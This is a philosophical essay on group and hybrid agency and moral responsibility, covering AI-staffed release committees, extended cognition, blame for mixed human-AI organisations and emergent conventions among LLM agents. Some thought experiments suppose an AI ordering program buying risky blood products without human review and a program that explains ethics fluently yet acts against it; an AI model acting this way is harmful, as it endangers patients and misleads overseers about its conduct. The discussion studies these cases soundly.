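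This is much of what makes the argument for group agency persuasive. An agent needs representations and goals that are coherent enough to guide action, and a group that simply adopts the majority view on each question may not have them. The group has to keep its judgements consistent with one another, so it will sometimes overrule most of its members.

### When two members are copies

The divergence requires members to disagree in a particular pattern. Suppose the hospital replaces the engineer with a second copy of the AI reviewer, and the two copies always make the same judgements. Both accept *q* and reject *p*. Now *p* has one vote, *q* has three and refusal has one, so the committee allows the release under either voting method.

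The same happens on any other set of questions. Two identical votes out of three are always a majority, so the committee's judgements are the copies' judgements, and they are consistent whenever a copy's are. This is a special case of a theorem in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002). The theorem applies when an odd number of members can be arranged from left to right so that, on every claim, those who accept it stand on one side and those who reject it on the other. Majority voting then always yields the judgements of the member in the middle. With one doctor and two copies, such an arrangement always exists, and a copy stands in the middle.

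The voting rule still treats everyone equally, since swapping two ballots doesn't change the result. But in practice the doctor never affects the outcome, and the company that supplies the reviewer effectively controls the committee.

Copies remove the dilemma only if members who reliably vote together form a majority. Suppose that in a committee of five, the doctor accepts both claims, two copies of one model accept only *p*, and two copies of another accept only *q*. Then *p* and *q* each win by three votes to two, but refusal loses by four votes to one. Copies of a language model also don't always agree, because they may receive different documents or choose some of their words at random.

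A committee dominated by copies of one reviewer could still satisfy List's three conditions, since it would have a record of its judgements, a purpose and the power to stop a release. But one could predict everything the committee does from a description of that reviewer, so the discursive dilemma would no longer be a reason to recognise the committee as a further agent.

### Whether the group is only a useful description

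Sceptics can accept all of this and still deny that the committee is an agent. They can argue that six votes on *p* and *q*, together with a rule, fully explain why it refuses release. Calling the refusal the committee's own decision may be convenient, like saying that a river wants to reach the sea, but that doesn't make it true. Parfit's view that people merely attribute a decision to a group fits this objection well.

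For a committee of three, the objection is largely right. Anyone can quickly derive the decision from the minutes, and List's argument applies only where explanations must refer to the group. The mismatch between premises and conclusion does not show that the committee is an agent, because a spreadsheet that counts the votes would produce the same mismatch. The discursive dilemma proves only that a group can hold a position that most of its members, or even all of them, do not hold.

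An airline with ten thousand employees is a harder case for the sceptic. Its goals and its picture of the market explain why it would have dropped a route even with a different staff. One might say that only observers with limited time need this kind of explanation, but a tireless observer who followed each employee and recorded every meeting that led to the decision would still not know that a different staff would have made it too. People explain one another in the same way. A neuroscientist who could trace every signal in a woman's brain as she walks to the kitchen would still have reason to say that she wanted tea.

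Sceptics will object that the woman also feels thirst, so her desire is real whether or not it helps anybody predict what she does. List's definition of intentional agency does not require experience, and someone who thinks that beliefs and desires do require it will not accept what he says about companies. For those who accept the definition, how far a group counts as an agent depends on how much the group-level explanation adds. Researchers have tried to measure this with formal tests. The group-level explanation adds nothing for the queue, little for the release committee and a great deal for the airline.

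### Fitness to be held responsible

Being an intentional agent is not enough for blame, as the scheduling program showed. Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, sets out the three conditions that List and Pettit's book places on group agents. The agent must face a choice between options that are good or bad, right or wrong. It must also have the understanding and evidence to judge those options, and the control to choose between them. List's later conditions are almost the same, but explicitly require the agent to be able to respond to its moral judgements.

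Volkswagen, which deliberately broke emissions laws, is Piovarchy's example of a company that meets the conditions. The extra pollution harmed other people, the company understood that harm, and nobody forced it to break the laws.

The release committee faces a morally significant choice, because a bad program can harm patients. It is less clear whether the committee can judge that choice, because its agenda consists of *p* and *q*, and neither claim concerns right and wrong. All three members might think it unfair to release a program that keeps patients who need an interpreter waiting longer, but the committee cannot adopt this view as its own. The theory of group agency allows a wider agenda. As List explains, Franz Dietrich extended the formal model of judgement aggregation to many kinds of logic, including deontic logic, which deals with obligation and permission. So the committee could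 let any member propose a claim such as "we ought not to release this program" and then vote on it.

Voting on moral claims is still not enough. Under the present rule, the committee would have to release the program if the risk was low, even if it had voted that releasing it would be wrong. To respond to its moral judgements, it needs a rule that lets them affect its decisions. It also needs evidence, in this case waiting times broken down by language. And if the AI reviewer has the casting vote on a moral question that it does not understand, the committee may not understand the question either.

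The committee lacks control if the supplier installs updates automatically. If the committee has the power to stop updates, it and the technician who must block the installation can both be in control, in different ways. The technician controls her own actions, while the committee controls whether the program goes into use, because its decision ensures that whoever is on duty will block it. Holding the committee responsible therefore does not excuse the technician, the people who vote on the committee or those who wrote its rule, since each may share responsibility through that role.

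Few small committees will meet every condition without changes. The conditions are still useful to whoever sets up a committee, because each unmet condition suggests a change, such as a wider agenda, better records or a working veto.

### Groups built to do wrong

Piovarchy imagines ACME Co., whose founders wrote its constitution so that it cannot count harm to the environment as a reason against anything profitable. ACME cuts down a rainforest and poisons the water, knowing what the poison will do. It cannot form the judgement that it should stop, or cannot act on it, so List and Pettit's conditions seem to excuse it. It would be strange if a company could escape blame by making sure in advance that it would never take the harm it does into account. List and Pettit hint at such cases in their book but think them unlikely in practice.

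One answer is to blame the founders. They may well deserve it, but the villagers who lose their water also seem right to blame ACME, and the founders might be long dead. Another answer traces the company's guilt back to an earlier time when it could still have avoided becoming like this. Piovarchy objects that the later harm was often unforeseeable at that time, and that tracing gets the amount of blame wrong. It would make somebody who tries heroin once, knowing that it is addictive, fully to blame for everything he later does because of the addiction. Tracing also doesn't work for a company that had its constitution from the first day, because there was no earlier time when it could have avoided becoming like this.

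Piovarchy prefers an *attributionist* account, which bases blame on the values an agent's action expresses. An agent is blameworthy if its action reflects an objectionable judgement about what counts as a reason, even if it could not have judged otherwise. Someone who fails to save a drowning child because he cannot swim expresses no contempt for the child. ACME knows that the poison will harm people and releases it anyway, so it treats the harm as no reason to stop. Piovarchy contrasts ACME with Wonka Co., which pours the same poison into a river but does not know it is poisonous and has no reason to check. Neither company can respond properly to the harm, but only ACME's conduct shows disregard for its victims.

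The account also allows for degrees of blame and agency. Other things being equal, a government's immoral decision is more blameworthy if all its voters supported it than if 51 percent did, because it is more fully the government's own. But a government can also be more blameworthy when a badly designed procedure keeps overriding voters who want to do the right thing. Piovarchy thinks people blame such a government more, because the procedure works like a bias in the group's character. If the procedure produces decisions at random, however, the group is less of an agent, like a small child.

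Piovarchy uses the same account to answer the philosopher Thompson, who argues that groups cannot be blameworthy because they cannot feel guilt. On Thompson's view, blame aims to make wrongdoers care about the people they have wronged, and a group can imitate remorse but cannot care. Piovarchy replies that people also blame the dead, and politicians on television who will never hear them. Blame in these cases makes more sense as a protest against the attitude behind the wrong, and people can protest against a company's attitude whether or not it can feel anything.

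Suppose the release committee has a report showing that the new program will make patients who need an interpreter wait longer. The committee's rule gives it no way to consider this fact, so it approves the program. By List and Pettit's conditions, the committee may be excused because it could not form the relevant judgement. On Piovarchy's account, it resembles ACME and is open to blame. If the committee had no report and no reason to ask for one, it would instead resemble Wonka.

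The weakest step in this argument is from ignoring a harm to judging that it does not matter. The scheduling program might have data on each patient's language and waiting time but an objective that gives no weight to differences between groups. Like ACME, it would have the information and proceed regardless, yet few people would say that it holds these patients in contempt. Piovarchy can answer that blame requires an agent that assesses reasons, and that the program only calculates. But a company whose constitution forbids it to consider a kind of harm does not assess that harm either. The difference must lie in what else ACME can do, such as weighing other reasons, understanding what its victims will suffer and explaining its choices. A company can do these things because the people in it can, so it is much less certain that a group made up largely of machines can be blamed in the same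 way.

### Artificial intelligence with social hardware

List sees both companies and machines as artificial agents that pursue goals and can change the lives of many people. In his view, a group agent is an artificially intelligent system whose hardware is social rather than electronic. A computer stores its picture of the world in memory and updates it by running a program, while a company stores its picture in files, minutes and what its staff know, and updates it by holding meetings.

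We can test the comparison by replacing the release committee's human members one at a time, first the doctor and then the engineer, with programs that judge exactly as they do. The rule, the votes and the decisions stay the same. If the original committee was an intentional agent because of how it formed and acted on its judgements, so is the final one, although it contains no humans. It would be arbitrary to accept the agency of companies and reject that of every machine just because a machine is not made of people. Anyone who is certain that no machine could be an agent also needs to explain why the original committee was one.

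The comparison works less well for moral agency. Members of a human committee can take up a question of fairness because they already understand fairness, and they may notice a problem that nobody put on the agenda. They can also refuse to carry out a rule that has become monstrous. Replacements that reproduce the members' votes on *p* and *q* need not have any of these abilities, so two committees with identical records could differ in whether they can recognise a wrong. A committee of machines that make moral judgements could pass List's test, but its designers would have to build in the abilities that human members already have.

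## Humans and machines acting as one agent

The doctor, the engineer and the AI reviewer on the release committee judge separately and combine their judgments only by voting. Other people work with machines much more closely. Suppose a radiologist at the same hospital reads wrist X-rays with a diagnostic model that marks possible fractures and gives each one a confidence score. She dismisses some marks and adds marks for fractures the model missed, and an engineer uses her corrections to retrain it. After a year, nobody can easily say which of the two found a given fracture. Such a pair is a candidate for a hybrid agent, a single agent that acts well or badly as a whole.

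### Thinking with a notebook

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a notebook of whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, just as somebody else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook is literally part of Otto's memory, because he always has it with him, relies on it, trusts its contents and accepted each entry when he wrote it.

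Their view, extended cognition, starts from one person and adds tools. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins started from whole teams and their equipment, an approach called distributed cognition. Before an airliner lands, for example, the crew look up the right speeds for its weight on a card and set markers at those speeds on the rim of the airspeed dial. During the approach, the pilots can compare the needle with the markers, so nobody has to keep the numbers in mind.

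If Otto's notebook holds some of his beliefs, and his beliefs are among his reasons for acting, then those reasons may belong to something larger than Otto. *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy* (2010) draws this conclusion and asks whether that larger thing could be a moral agent.

Heersmink thinks that a person and a tool together can at least be an agent. In his view, the degree to which a tool is part of someone's thinking depends on how much information flows in each direction, how long the connection lasts, how far the user trusts the tool and how little she has to think about using it. Otto's notebook scores high on these measures, while a traffic sign scores low. Heersmink also requires a centre of control, somebody whose intentions the system carries out. Otto and his notebook have one, but a large laboratory may not, even if its results depend on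 dozens of researchers and instruments. Heersmink does not count a laboratory without such a centre as an agent.

The notebook is still not an agent, because only Otto believes or intends anything. Heersmink argues that a whole can have moral agency even if its artefacts have none. This answers the common objection that a machine without a mind cannot be part of a moral agent. But it does not show that a new moral agent has appeared, since Otto was already one and the notebook at most extends him.

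### Cars, ropes and ultrasound scans

Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, argues that people act alone far less often than they think. A student cannot look up a book in an online catalogue without the database, hardware and software, so in Hanson's view the student and these components carry out the search together. He calls such a combination an *extended agency* and holds that it can be morally responsible for what it does.

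In one of Hanson's examples, two people plan a murder. One provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, and the other runs the victim over with a car. Hanson agrees that responsibility requires awareness and free choice, which only the two people have. But nobody can be responsible for running the victim over unless it happens, and it could not have happened without the car. He therefore assigns responsibility to the two people and the car together, though not to the car by itself. He treats praise the same way. If one person climbs down a well on a rope to save a child and another pulls them both up, he credits the rescuers and the rope together.

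The argument's weak step is from being necessary for an act to sharing responsibility for it. The victim's presence in the street was as necessary to the murder as the car, but the victim bears none of the blame. Hanson explains in a note that he leaves out factors that are constant or hardly matter, such as gravity or the make of the car, but the victim's presence was not constant and it mattered. Hanson first defended the idea in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency* (2008), where he treated moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. In *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough* (2008), Giere replied that causal necessity is not enough to assign moral responsibility to an object.

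Hanson also argues that his theory explains why a person's responsibility grows with the means she has to act. A woman has a little responsibility on a bicycle, more in a car and vastly more as a president who can order a nuclear attack. Since she is the same person throughout, he infers that there must be three different responsible subjects. A simpler explanation is that she faces three different choices, and a careless choice can do far more harm as president than on a bicycle.

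Hanson suggests that when a court suspends a reckless driver's licence, it is breaking up a harmful combination of driver and car. Heersmink finds this insight valuable but points out that the punishment bothers only the driver. He accepts that extended agencies exist but holds only the human controller responsible for what they do.

Philosophers use *intentionality* for the way a mental state is about something, as when someone sees a tree or fears a dog. Starting from perception, Verbeek's *Cyborg intentionality* distinguishes three ways technology can be involved in it. People may perceive the world through an artefact, such as spectacles; an artefact may merge with the body, as an implant does; or it may have its own directedness, which adds to its user's. The third kind, *composite intentionality*, fits the radiologist quite well, because the model picks out patterns of brightness and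 she sees a wrist. *Composite Intentionality and Responsibility for an Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Redaelli, 2022) applies the idea to AI and extends it to responsibility.

The extension needs its own argument, because the radiologist and the model can both be directed at the same image without jointly intending to do anything about it. Verbeek's best-known moral case, ultrasound in pregnancy, lacks the same argument. As Heersmink retells it, the scan shows an enlarged foetus that looks separate from the mother's body, reveals its sex and may show signs of heart disease or Down's syndrome. The foetus becomes a possible patient, and the parents face a decision about abortion they might not otherwise have faced. Verbeek concludes that moral agency is spread across people and technology, though he does not attribute it to the scanner itself. Heersmink replies that the scanner only supplies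 information to the parents, who never interact with it. The technician who operates it is a better candidate for an extended agent, but she doesn't decide about the pregnancy.

### Criteria for a single agent

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) sets out when a person and an AI system form one agent. It proposes three criteria, none of which requires the machine to be conscious:

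- **Goal alignment.** The parts work towards the same goals. The machine need not understand these goals, but people must specify them and make sure that it reliably follows them.
- **Functional complementarity.** Each part contributes something the other lacks, so that together they can do what neither could do alone.
- **Stable interactivity.** The parts keep working together reliably and adjust to each other when conditions change.

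The radiologist and the model can fail the test of goal alignment even though they seem to share the goal of finding fractures. Suppose the hospital bought the model to reduce the number of follow-up scans and set it to mark only fractures it detects with at least 90 percent confidence. The radiologist wants nobody to go home with an untreated break, but the model's settings allow some breaks to be missed in order to reduce scans. She might not notice this mismatch for months.

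It is easier to show that the clinician and the model complement each other. The model has learned from far more images than she will ever see, and it doesn't get tired. She can ask where it hurts, and she knows that the patient plays the piano for a living.

Stable interactivity takes time to develop. The radiologist learns that a middling score on a child's wrist often indicates a growth plate, the softer tissue near the end of a growing bone where new bone forms, rather than a fracture. The model improves on such images as the engineer retrains it with the radiologist's corrections. A new X-ray machine could undo much of this progress if its images differ from those in the training data. The article calls such breakdowns "coupling failures" and adds that they can also start with the person, such as when a clinician misunderstands the program's output.

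A radiologist and a machine that meet all three criteria might still be just a person using an excellent tool. According to the article, the radiologist keeps her own agency and can change the goals of the combined system, which a cell in a body cannot do. This makes it harder to see why the combined system is an agent in addition to her. The article therefore proposes a stricter test, called strong equivalence. It requires continuous feedback in both directions that joins the two processes into a single one. Processes that only run side by side do not pass, even if they produce good results.

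The radiologist and the model probably fail this standard, because retraining every few months is not continuous feedback. The article denies strong equivalence to AI in medical diagnosis, on the ground that AI cannot understand a patient's feelings or circumstances as a doctor can. Yet it presents a radiologist and a tumour-detection system as a successful case of integration. So its three criteria describe good teamwork, but the team counts as an agent only if it meets a further condition, which the article's own medical examples may not meet.

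### Cognitive bloat

The stricter test is meant to prevent *cognitive bloat*, in which every useful tool counts as part of the agent that uses it. When a scholar writes a paper, search engines and Wikipedia contribute much to her reasoning. If contributing were enough, her mind would extend to servers she has never seen. Heersmink warns of a parallel "moral bloat", in which moral agency extends to too many artefacts.

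To avoid this, *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* separates instrumental contributions, which merely help, from constitutive ones. A constitutive part must be inseparable from the system's way of processing information and indispensable to it. Indispensability is a poor test for the things in the radiologist's office. She can't read any images without electricity, but the power station is not part of her. The model is not strictly indispensable, because she can still read wrist images when it is out of order, though more slowly.

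Mutual adjustment works better as a criterion, though it reduces the bloat without eliminating it. The philosopher Robert Rupert objected to counting Otto's notebook as memory because it behaves so differently from a brain. Old memories in a brain interfere with new ones, but entries in a notebook don't affect one another. The article's reply is that an AI system, unlike a notebook, changes in response to its user and changes her in turn. This criterion rules out the anatomy atlas on the radiologist's shelf, but not a search engine that learns from the scholar's clicks while she learns how to phrase her queries.

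Heersmink accepts that there is no clear boundary between a tool and a part, but on his account the boundary makes no difference to who deserves blame. Apple's maps program, introduced in 2012, directed drivers in Alaska onto an airport taxiway. He holds the designers responsible, and to some degree any driver who followed such an instruction without thinking, but not the program or the combination of program and driver.

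### Devices that enlarge or diminish their users

Coupling a person with a machine matters more if it can determine whether that person is a moral agent at all, and Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* that it can. They discuss AI-extenders, devices that take over part of a person's thinking but do not act on their own. A moral agent, on the definition they adopt, can choose freely, can deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to act on her conclusion. An extender might give a person one of these capacities or take it away.

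The following cases are thought experiments, though much of the technology exists. Riku cares about other people's feelings but cannot read them, so he often upsets someone without noticing and never considers what he should do about it. A helmet that detects emotions in faces and voices lets him notice and consider how to respond, which makes him responsible for his behaviour in situations where he previously was not. Reko, a busy father, installs an assistant that plans his days, drafts his messages and sometimes advises him to drop a task. Eventually his choices come from the app and are no longer free. Jari buys a memory aid that sometimes feeds him vivid images of events that never happened, so his moral reasoning starts from false beliefs.

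Riku's helmet seems to be part of the moral agent, while Reko's assistant seems to be an outside force that prevents a moral agent from acting as one. To explain the difference, Telakivi and colleagues consider the proposal that whatever helps provide a moral agent's capacities belongs to the agent, and whatever suppresses them does not. Oddly, this implies that if a faulty update made the helmet misread faces, it would immediately stop being part of Riku, even though he wore it and relied on it exactly as before. The proposal may still be a sensible way to decide what to credit to Riku and what to excuse, but it is a poor way to determine whether the helmet is part of him.

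Closer coupling between a person and a machine can improve what the pair achieves while weakening the moral agency of the person, the only one of the two that has any. Clark and Chalmers count Otto's trust in his notebook as a reason to include it in his mind, and Heersmink counts both trust and effortless use. By these measures, the radiologist and the model are most fully one system when she has stopped checking its marks, which is also when she is least likely to notice that it misses fractures in some group of patients. Telakivi and colleagues describe a taxi driver who finds her way expertly with a navigation app but hardly at all without it.

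### Groups with human and artificial members

Telakivi and colleagues use A[E] for a person with an extender and A+E for a collective agent formed by a person and an artificial agent. Otto and his notebook are an example of A[E], a single agent with an addition. A mixed group is an example of A+E, if it is an agent at all.

The programme of the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* workshop, held at Oxford in July 2025, included the questions of whether a program can be a member of such a group and how its presence would affect the group's responsibility. "(AI)gential Replacement", a paper in progress whose abstract appears alongside *AI Declaration*, proposes that a program is a member if it occupies an "agential role", a position with the power to make decisions or commitments that count as the group's own. A purchasing program whose orders bind the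 hospital would therefore be a member, but the coffee machine would not. This is a middle way between counting every machine that contributes to an organisation, which might include the coffee machine, and requiring members to be conscious, which would leave an organisation run almost entirely by programs with almost no members.

Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, asks when such a group deserves blame. He begins with Britain's National Health Service, which gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products although the risk of infection was known. Many individuals made mistakes, but each may bear only a small share of the blame, and he thinks that only the group is fully culpable for a catastrophe of that size. His argument about mixed groups runs as follows:

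1. An agent is culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters. A dog that dirties the carpet is annoying but not guilty.
2. Humans have this grasp. AI systems, at least current and near-future ones, do not.
3. A group can grasp moral matters through its members, just as Boeing builds aircraft through its members.
4. An agent is culpable for a particular act only if it had the capacity to bring its moral grasp to bear on that act.
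5. A mixed group is therefore culpable for an act only if humans play an appropriate role in bringing it about.

Suppose one program orders blood products for the hospital and another approves the orders. The ordering program switches to a cheaper supplier with a known infection problem, and patients receive the products the next day. The hospital's human board learns of the change from a monthly report. The hospital has moral grasp, because its board understands that one must not infect patients to save money. But the hospital could not apply that understanding to this order, so on Storrs-Fox's view it is not culpable for placing the order.

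Adding a human to the process may not be enough. If a pharmacist has to approve 2,400 orders in an eight-hour shift, she has 12 seconds for each, and the hospital's moral understanding hardly influences the decision. Storrs-Fox does not specify which roles humans must fill. According to another abstract published with *AI Declaration*, morally capable members must be suitably distributed across the relevant roles and remain "causally and normatively connected" to the group's actions. Here, that would presumably mean a pharmacist who sees the infection data, has time to read them and can refuse an order. Experiments on delegation are needed to test whether people in such posts use their judgement.

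The argument appears to let organisations avoid blame, since a hospital could remove its human staff from every decision that might go wrong. It would then resemble ACME, whose founders built it to ignore environmental harm. The hospital could still be culpable for removing its staff, since humans made that decision, but tracing blame back to it may again give the wrong amount. Storrs-Fox instead concludes that regulators and company leaders should insist on structures with humans in the right places.

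Step 3 needs more support than he gives it, because a group that can get its moral grasp from its members might also be able to get it in another way. In a hospital, one program might detect harm to patients, another compare that harm with a list of duties, and a third stop any order that violates those duties. The group as a whole might then respond to moral considerations although no single program understands them, much as the release committee can hold a view that most of its members reject. According to the second abstract, however, moral properties cannot arise in a group if they are entirely absent among its members. List requires a group to be able to make moral judgements and respond to them, and those conditions do not obviously rule out the three programs. The dispute depends on whether moral grasp is more than a reliable response to the right considerations.

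### Why not blame only the humans?

Storrs-Fox argues that in many cases the human members of a mixed group do not form a smaller group agent that could be blamed without including the programs. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, do not usually form a group agent, because they have no separate goals as a group and act together only as part of the whole company. Replacing all the right-handed employees with programs would not make the left-handed ones an agent. The human members of a mixed group may be just as scattered, with one in purchasing, one in the pharmacy and one answering complaints.

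This reply works only where the humans have no organisation of their own, and he claims no more than that. An all-human hospital board meets, votes and sets goals, so it may well be a group agent inside the larger one. But its acts are separate from the larger agent's. The board can be guilty of appointing the ordering program without safeguards, which is a different wrong from giving patients infected blood.

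### Remorse on a group's behalf

In *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, Collins believes that blame requires feeling as well as judgement. She argues that complex machines can meet List and Pettit's conditions on choice, judgement and control, since a machine can count as understanding its evidence in the same way a company can. Yet she thinks it would be a mistake to blame a present-day machine, because it cannot suffer. One function of blame is to make the wrongdoer feel remorse, and forgiveness also depends on remorse. She therefore adds a further condition, the capacity for *moral self-awareness*, which is a felt awareness that one has done, is doing or will do wrong.

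A company has no feelings apart from those of its members. But according to Collins, a member's feeling can belong to the group if she has it within the scope of her role, because of that role, while performing it, and from the group's point of view. Suppose the hospital's complaints manager reads letters from infected patients and is overcome by the thought that "we did this to them". She joined long after the order and has done nothing wrong. If her job requires her to take such letters seriously on the hospital's behalf, her remorse is the hospital's remorse. Her hunger before lunch doesn't belong to the hospital, because it has nothing to do with her role.

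One objection is that the only pang of remorse here occurs in the manager. Collins agrees that there is only one pang, but replies that an emotion also includes beliefs and concerns, which in this case come from the hospital. Her own example is a university that falls in the rankings. A lecturer who privately doesn't care about rankings may feel humiliated as a member of staff, and Collins attributes that humiliation to the university.

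The example shows that people can have feelings in a role that they would not have outside it. But the feeling may not belong to the organisation, since the lecturer may just as well feel humiliated on the university's behalf. If blame is a protest against an attitude, as Piovarchy holds, a group can deserve blame without feeling anything, so the extra condition is unnecessary.

Collins and Storrs-Fox set different requirements for a group of humans and machines. Collins holds that one suitably placed member is enough to make a group morally self-aware, so a hospital run by programs could qualify because of its complaints manager. Storrs-Fox would still excuse the hospital for any order that no human could have influenced. To meet both requirements, a group would need people who can feel that an action is wrong as well as people who can prevent it, and they might have different jobs.

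### If the programs understand right and wrong

Step 2 of Storrs-Fox's argument, which denies moral grasp to AI systems, is the step most likely to need revision. In 2019, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* reported a majority view that the robots and AI agents of the time did not meet the conditions of moral agency. Language models have since become able to discuss moral questions at length. If LLM agents have moral grasp, or come to have it, a mixed group still needs members with moral grasp in the right roles, but those members need not be human. The hospital could then be culpable for the infected blood even if no person ever saw the order.

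Whether an LLM agent could supply moral grasp depends on what moral grasp is. Collins mentions two accounts of moral understanding. Alison Hills holds that it involves giving and following moral explanations and drawing moral inferences, and Paulina Sliwa that it involves a high degree of moral knowledge. Collins thinks both accounts could apply to machines as well as to groups, and neither refers to feeling. If moral grasp is understanding of this sort, an LLM agent could supply it. If it includes the capacity for remorse, humans remain necessary unless LLM agents can feel, and good answers to moral questions would not show whether they can.

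Even on the less demanding view, a fluent explanation is weak evidence of understanding. The ordering program might write an excellent paragraph on why hospitals must not trade safety for savings and then buy the cheaper, riskier product. A better test would vary the facts and check whether the orders change. If a program with no explicit rule about infection accepts a 20 percent discount when the infection risk is one in a million but refuses it when the risk is one in a hundred, its understanding is at least affecting what it does. The test would also have to cover unfamiliar kinds of harm, since a program can learn to avoid infections without understanding why they matter.

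If the programs understood right and wrong, one reason for blaming the group would also be weaker. Storrs-Fox holds the group responsible partly because each human's share of the blame may be very small. An ordering program that understood what it was doing and could have refused might itself be culpable, alongside the hospital. But if the ordering and approving programs were copies of one model, both might overlook the same wrong, and the second check would add little.

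Authority matters as much for programs as for people. If the program that approves a hospital's orders recognises that an order is morally wrong but can only attach a comment that nobody reads until the end of the month, the hospital cannot use that moral understanding to stop the delivery.

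## Moral norms that grow out of repeated interaction

In the hospital examples so far, people and programs follow rules that somebody wrote. Norms can also form without an author, when agents interact repeatedly and keep doing what works. On this view, agents learn moral conduct, or selection favours it, because those who restrain themselves do better among others who do the same. The members of the group are the candidates for moral agency. The group need not be an agent itself, but it provides the conditions in which their restraint makes sense.

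### Why restraint can pay

Suppose the scheduling programs of many hospitals can lend each other interpreters by video. When two programs meet, each either lends its interpreters (cooperates) or keeps them and uses whatever the other lends (defects). If both lend, each hospital gains 3 points. If neither lends, each gains 1. If only one lends, its hospital gains 0 and the other gains 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A hospital gains more if its program keeps its interpreters, whatever the other program does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), yet both hospitals gain more if both programs lend than if neither does.

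Repeated meetings can make lending the better choice. Suppose each program permanently stops lending to any partner that has failed to lend once. If there is an even chance of another meeting after each one, a pair can expect two meetings. Lending throughout then earns an average of 2 × 3 = 6 points, and defecting from the start also earns an average of 5 + 1 = 6. If the chance of meeting again is any higher, lending earns more.

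Nallur and Collier (2019), in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, want to use this effect to produce ethical software. Their agents would play many different games, recognise each other from one game to the next and bargain over a shared code of conduct. They report no results, and they stipulate that an agent never breaks a code it has accepted. This leaves open the hardest question, which is why a self-interested agent should keep an agreement when it would gain by breaking it.

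The philosopher David Gauthier (1986) tried to answer that question in *Morals by Agreement*, even for people who may never meet again. He compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does what benefits her most at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps to fair arrangements even when she could gain by cheating, but only with people she expects to do the same. Gauthier argues that a rational person would choose to be a constrained maximiser, because other people can partly see what she is like and will cooperate only with someone they trust.

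### How good the recognition has to be

The argument depends on how well agents can tell cooperators from defectors. Suppose scheduling programs from a large population meet at random. A share *p* of them are conditional cooperators, which lend only to programs they take to be cooperators, and the rest always defect. Assume that cooperators always recognise each other but mistake a defector for a cooperator with probability *e*.

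A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability *p* and gets 3. Otherwise it meets a defector, and gets 0 if it makes a mistake and 1 if it does not. Its average is

3*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*) = 1 + 2*p* − *e*(1 − *p*).

A defector that meets a cooperator gets 5 if the cooperator makes a mistake and 1 if it does not. From another defector it always gets 1. Its average is

*p*(5*e* + 1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*pe*.

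Cooperators therefore do better when 2*p* − *e*(1 − *p*) is greater than 4*pe*, which means

*e* < 2*p* / (1 + 3*p*).

If half the programs are cooperators, the limit is 1 / 2.5 = 0.4, so cooperators earn more than defectors even if one defector in three fools them. If only a tenth are cooperators, the limit drops to about 0.15. With an error rate of *e* = 0.2, cooperators earn more only if they make up more than a seventh of the population. If programs copy whichever strategy earns most, cooperation spreads above that share and dies out below it.

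The limit on *e* depends on the assumption that cooperators always recognise each other. If two cooperators recognise each other only half the time, and otherwise both defect, the limit halves, from 0.4 to 0.2 when *p* is 0.5.

A lone conditional cooperator among defectors lends to nobody, except by mistake, so an inspector might take it for another defector even after watching it for a year. If a second conditional cooperator joins, the two will lend to each other whenever they meet. Testing one program at a time can therefore miss a disposition to cooperate.

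Peter Danielson (1992), in *Artificial Morality*, wrote agents like Gauthier's as computer programs and let them play. Programs have an advantage over people here, because one can inspect another's code instead of guessing at its character. (There is a snag: two programs that each simulate the other before deciding will run for ever. A program can avoid this by cooperating only with exact copies of itself, but then it also turns away trustworthy strangers.)

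Danielson found a strategy that does better than Gauthier's against some opponents. His "reciprocal cooperator" cooperates only when it must to get the other agent's cooperation. It lends its interpreters to a conditional cooperator, and both gain 3. When it meets a naive program that lends to everybody, it keeps its interpreters and gains 5, where a conditional cooperator would have gained 3. If self-interest justifies the constraint, it seems to justify exploiting naive agents too.

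### Conventions among language models

Danielson chose his programs' strategies himself, but nobody writes out a strategy for an LLM agent, so researchers can put copies of a model together and see which conventions form. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 copies play the naming game. Two agents at a time each choose a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its own last five encounters and is not told that it belongs to a group. With three of the four models, groups settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement, but size can still be an obstacle in other set-ups. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus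 formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites work by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which agents agreed only below a critical group size that depended on the model.

The groups also had preferences that their members lacked. Given only the letters Q and M, a copy of Llama 3.1 with no memory chose M in 5,079 of 10,000 trials, or about half. Yet all 40 of its groups settled on M. The preference for M appeared by the third encounter. An agent that had failed to match its partner twice, playing M and then Q, next chose M 85 percent of the time, whereas one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. Small asymmetries like this pushed the group towards M, and each success with M made the next more likely. The effect was weaker in other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's groups chose M in 26 of 40 runs, which could be chance.

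Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn conventions by adding agents that always chose the other letter. With Llama 3, one such agent among 48 (2 percent) was enough to overturn the weaker convention. With Llama 2, it took 16 out of 24 (67 percent) to overturn the stronger one. With Claude, it took 5 out of 24 (21 percent) to overturn either convention, close to the 25 percent that earlier experiments found in groups of people. Each figure comes from ten runs or fewer.

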